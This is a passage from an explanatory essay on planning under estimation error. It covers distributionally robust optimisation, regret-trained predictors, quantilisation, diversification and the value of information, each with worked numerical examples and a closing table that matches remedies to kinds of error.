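|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% only | 68 | 62 | 52 | Wheat | 0 |
| 52% to 68% | 61.6 | 60.4 | 52 | Wheat | 0 |
| 45% to 75% | 56 | 59 | 52 | Barley | 6 |
| 5% to 100% | 24 | 51 | 52 | Letting | 16 |

If the true chance is in her set, her average earnings will be at least the worst-case figure for her choice, so the method protects her well against disappointment. Her regret may go up or down, since barley costs her 6 if the true chance is 60% and gains her 3 if it is 45%.

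The planner can choose the set's size by treating the set as a confidence interval for the unknown distribution, an interpretation the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes. Forty summers give a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the row from 45% to 75% is a 95% interval and the row from 52% to 68% is roughly a 68% interval. Whether she plants barley or wheat depends on which of these confidence levels she uses. As *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) points out, methods exist for finding the smallest set that meets a given confidence level, but the planner still has to choose the level. The same paper adds that robust plans mainly make results less variable and don't guarantee a better average.

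The alternative is to try several sizes. An algorithm in *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization* (2023) makes a plan for each size from one part of the data, scores the plans on another part and keeps the size with the best score. As with cross-validation, the winning score overestimates how well the plan will do.

For budgets, Kim and Jang suggest varying the tolerated chance of an overrun and plotting the best outcome available at each level. A hospital can then see how many more patients would survive if it accepted a given rise in that chance, before it decides how cautious to be.

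A set that is too large makes the estimates irrelevant. The farmer in the last row rents out her land because of a 5% chance for which her records give no support. *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (2025) notes that a large enough set turns the method back into planning for the single worst case. In a simulation with ten assets, *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) found that larger samples generally improved the portfolio. They helped little when the set was very large, because the most extreme possible returns then mostly determined the weights.

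In portfolio tests in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), results on new data improved as the set of probability distributions considered grew to a critical size, then worsened as it grew further. The portfolios also approached equal weights as the set grew, so an extremely cautious investor ends up following the 1/N rule.

### Training a predictor on regret

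*Decision-focused learning* changes the estimates, but evaluates them only by the decisions they lead to. Prediction models are usually trained to minimise squared error. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) instead trains them to minimise regret, which for each past case is the true cost of the plan that the prediction leads to, minus the lowest possible cost.

A less accurate predictor can lead to better decisions. Suppose the road through town always takes 45 minutes, while the motorway slows sharply in heavy traffic, and a modeller has to predict the motorway time with a straight line.

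| Traffic level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True motorway time | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Line with the smallest squared errors | 22 | 31 | 40 | 49 | 58 |
| A line with no regret | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |

The least-squares line is off by 8 minutes on average, but at traffic level 3 it leads drivers through town, which takes 5 minutes longer. The other line is off by 16 minutes on average but always leads drivers to the faster road. Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with two roads and 20 observations. Their least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place. The lines trained on regret look nothing like the data, but using them gives the faster road for all 20 observations.

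Such predictions are of little use for anything else. The no-regret line can predict a motorway trip of zero minutes, which is no help in scheduling a meeting. If a new bypass always takes 25 minutes, it is the best route at every traffic level, but a planner using the no-regret line would still choose the motorway at levels 0, 1 and 2. A planner using the least-squares line would make that mistake only at level 0. Decision-focused learning therefore loses the main convenience of plug-in planning, that people with different aims can share one set of predictions.

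Regret is also hard to minimise. A small change in the line usually changes no decision, so the training program can't tell which way to adjust it. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a smoother substitute that is never below the true loss. For two roads, let D be the true advantage of the faster one and D̂ its predicted advantage. The true loss is D if D̂ is negative and zero if it is positive. Their substitute reduces to

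max(0, D − 2D̂)

This falls steadily as the prediction moves towards the right road, and reaches zero when the predicted advantage is half the true one. In the route-finding experiments, a linear model trained this way beat random forests, a much more flexible method, even when the true relationship was strongly curved. The benefit of this training generally grew as the linear model became a worse fit for the true relationship.

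### When ordinary estimation is better

The motorway example depends on the straight line being the wrong shape. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proved that when the model has the right shape and there is enough data, ordinary estimation (by maximum likelihood) does better across the whole distribution of regret, not only on average. Under these conditions, regret follows the squared-error rule, and ordinary estimation makes the errors in the model's parameters as small as the data allow.

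Suppose a shop loses £1 for each unit of surplus stock or unmet demand. The best stock level is the median of demand. If the shop models demand as a bell curve, it can estimate the curve's centre by averaging past sales. If it instead picks the centre that would have minimised past costs, it gets the median of past sales. When demand does follow a bell curve, both methods estimate the best stock level, but the median of past sales is noisier and its expected regret is about 57% higher.

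If demand is lopsided, following an exponential distribution with an average of 100, the median is only 69. A shop that stocks the average then pays £73.58 a day, compared with £69.31 if it stocks the median, and more data won't help. So a planner who trusts her model's shape should estimate in the ordinary way. The case for training on regret is strongest when she knows the shape is wrong and can't fix it.

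### When one forecast isn't enough

Even the best training can fail if the model has to predict a single scenario. *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who splits her savings each year between a bank that pays 5% and shares whose return is equally likely to be anything from −100% to 170%. Her savings grow fastest in the long run if she keeps about 46.5% in the bank. But if she plans for a single return on shares, she will put everything in shares when that return is above 5% and everything in the bank when it is below, so no single forecast leads her to the best split.

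Schutte and colleagues proved that planning on a single scenario fails exactly when the best decision overall is not the best decision for any one scenario. If the outcome depends linearly on the uncertain quantity, as travel time does, predicting the average is enough.

It does arise when flexibility costs money. The first version of the same paper gives an example, restated here with train tickets. Two colleagues will either both travel or both stay at home, with equal probability. Single tickets cost £40 each, with £30 refunded if unused. A joint ticket costs £70 with no refund, and a ticket on the day costs £70 per person. Two singles cost £50 on average after refunds, while the joint ticket costs £70 and waiting until the day costs £70 on average. Yet someone who knew in advance would buy the joint ticket if the trip was on and nothing if it was off.

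Schutte and colleagues propose predicting several scenarios and planning for all of them together. In their experiments, two scenarios were enough for significantly better decisions. In the savings example, planning for two equally likely returns of −50% and 130% leads to the best split, although their average of 40% is higher than the true average of 35%.

### Choosing at random near the top

All the rules so far pick the option that scores highest on some measure. If a few options have enormously inflated scores, these rules will pick one of them. A planner can limit her optimisation by choosing at random from, say, the top 10% of options, a method AI safety researchers call *quantilisation*.

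Suppose she has 10,000 options whose true values and ordinary errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, ten of the options also have a flaw that gives them a very high score even though their true value is −20.

| How she chooses | Average true value, no flawed options | Average true value, ten flawed options |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 0 | −0.02 |
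| At random from the top 10% | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.88 | −0.28 |
| The highest score | 2.72 | −20 |

Choosing at random from the top 10% of a list makes any option at most ten times as likely to be picked as choosing at random from the whole list. The average harm is therefore at most ten times as high too. This limit holds even if the planner doesn't know what the flaws look like, but it is low only if a random choice from the whole list does little harm on average. If one option in ten were flawed, every option in the top 10% could be flawed.

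When the errors are ordinary noise, this method only loses value, because the highest-scoring plan would have been worth more than twice as much. The method suits heavy-tailed errors, where a few very wrong scores cause most of the harm. The planner also has to choose the fraction without knowing how common the flaws are, and in this example the top 1% is already too narrow.

### Spreading effort across options

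A planner who can divide her resources among several options doesn't have to rely on one estimate. Whether she should divide them depends on how the value of each option grows with the effort she puts into it.

Suppose a funder thinks her budget would achieve 10 if spent on one problem and 8 if spent on another, but the true figures are the other way round. If value is proportional to money, spending everything on the problem she ranks first achieves 8, an equal split achieves 9 and the best choice achieves 10. Splitting halves her regret in this case, from 2 to 1, but it achieves 1 less than backing her first choice whenever her ranking is right. If she ranks such pairs correctly 70% of the time, backing her first choice achieves 9.4 on average and splitting achieves 9. She should split only if she cares more about avoiding the worst result than about the average.

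With diminishing returns, splitting the money is usually better on average too. If value grows with the square root of the money, so that four times the money achieves twice as much, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the squares of the two figures.

| Plan | Value if her estimates are right | Value if the true figures are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to her favourite | 10.0 | 8.0 |
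| The split that would be best if her estimates were right (61:39) | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Equal split | 12.7 | 12.7 |

If she gets the order wrong, she loses only about 2% when she splits the money by her estimates, and under 1% when she divides it equally. Her estimates of leverage hardly matter here, because changing the split slightly from the best one barely changes the value.

Spreading also helps when options fail in different conditions or when results compound. Suppose the farmer can also plant a crop that earns 20 in a dry summer and 100 in a wet one. If she plants half her land with it and half with wheat, she earns 60 whatever the weather, which is more than barley's worst case of 59. The saver who keeps 46.5% of her money in the bank and the rest in shares grows her wealth by about 13% a year in the long run, compared with 5% in the bank alone and a slight loss in shares alone. Similarly,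 averaging the robot demonstrations worked because their errors partly cancelled.

But some work, such as building a single large laboratory, achieves nothing until it is nearly complete, so splitting the money between two such projects may waste all of it.

### Paying for a better estimate

The planner may also be able to postpone the choice and measure again. The most she should pay for this is the *value of information*, which is the expected value of choosing after the result minus the expected value of choosing now:

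value of information = E[highest expected value after the result] − highest expected value now

Suppose option A is worth 50 for certain, and option B has a 40% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. B is worth 40 on average, so without more information a planner takes A. A perfect test would let her take B in the 40% of cases where it is worth 100 and A in the rest, for an average of 70. The test is therefore worth 20. That is also her expected regret from choosing A now, since B would have been worth 50 more in 40% of cases.

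Real tests make mistakes. If the test is right 80% of the time whether B is good or bad, it recommends B with probability

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

After a positive result, the chance that B is good is 0.32/0.44, or 73%, so she switches to B. After a negative result the chance is 14%, and she stays with A. Her average is then 0.32 × 100 + 0.56 × 50 = 60, which makes this test worth 10.

| How often the test is right | Chance that B is good after a positive result | Value of the test |
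|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20 |
| 80% | 73% | 10 |
| 70% | 61% | 5 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 45% | 0 |

A test that is right 55% of the time gives her some information about B, but even after a positive result B is worth only 45 on average, so she takes A regardless. If one option is best after every possible result, the value of information is zero. Her expected value for that option may rise or fall with the result, but its average over all the results equals her current expected value.

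This also applies to tests of AI models. If safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of a dangerous capability is above 1%, a test that can only move the estimated chance from 20% to somewhere between 5% and 50% has no value for deciding whether to use them.

The calculation uses the planner's own probabilities, so if she is overconfident about A, she will also undervalue a test that could show she is wrong. An option she keeps rejecting because it is poorly measured, like treatment B in the hospital records, is often a good candidate for a small trial.

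### Matching remedies to errors

The table includes the main corrections and planning methods from earlier sections. "Does nothing" means that the remedy leaves the choice or the error unchanged.

| Kind of error | Helps | Does nothing | Can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error, when the planner only ranks the affected options | No remedy needed | Subtracting the same amount from every estimate | Paying for a correction that can't change the order |
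| Shared error, when she compares with a limit or a safe alternative | Checking the estimates against known results | More data of the same kind | Pessimism, if the estimates are already too low |
| Independent noise, equally reliable estimates | Better measurement; shrinkage for the value she reports; spreading effort if returns diminish | Pessimism or shrinkage, as far as the choice is concerned | Choosing at random near the top; splitting the data before choosing |
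| Independent noise, unequally reliable estimates | Shrinkage; pessimism, if a good option is well measured | Subtracting the same amount from every estimate | Pessimism, if the good options are poorly measured |
| Model of the wrong shape | A better model; decision-focused learning; a test that doesn't rely on the model | More data; sample splitting | A longer search for the highest prediction |
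| Model of the right shape, noisy parameters | Ordinary estimation with more data | A longer search, once she has found the plan with the best estimate | Decision-focused learning, if data are plentiful |
| Model errors that build up over a long plan | A shorter horizon; pessimism about rarely tried actions | Searching more plans with the same model | A shorter horizon, if the model is accurate |
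| Rare, enormous overestimates | Choosing at random near the top; checking the winner independently | Shrinking every score by the same fraction | A longer search |
| Wrong size of a risk or return, when she sets an amount | Fractional Kelly; a robust plan with a moderate set | Corrections that only improve the ranking | Correcting twice for the same error; a set that is far too large |
| Single forecast where the best plan is a compromise | Planning for several scenarios | A more accurate single forecast | Committing everything to the forecast |
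| Precise estimate of the wrong quantity | Measuring the right quantity, at least on a sample | More data on the wrong quantity | Optimising harder against the estimate |
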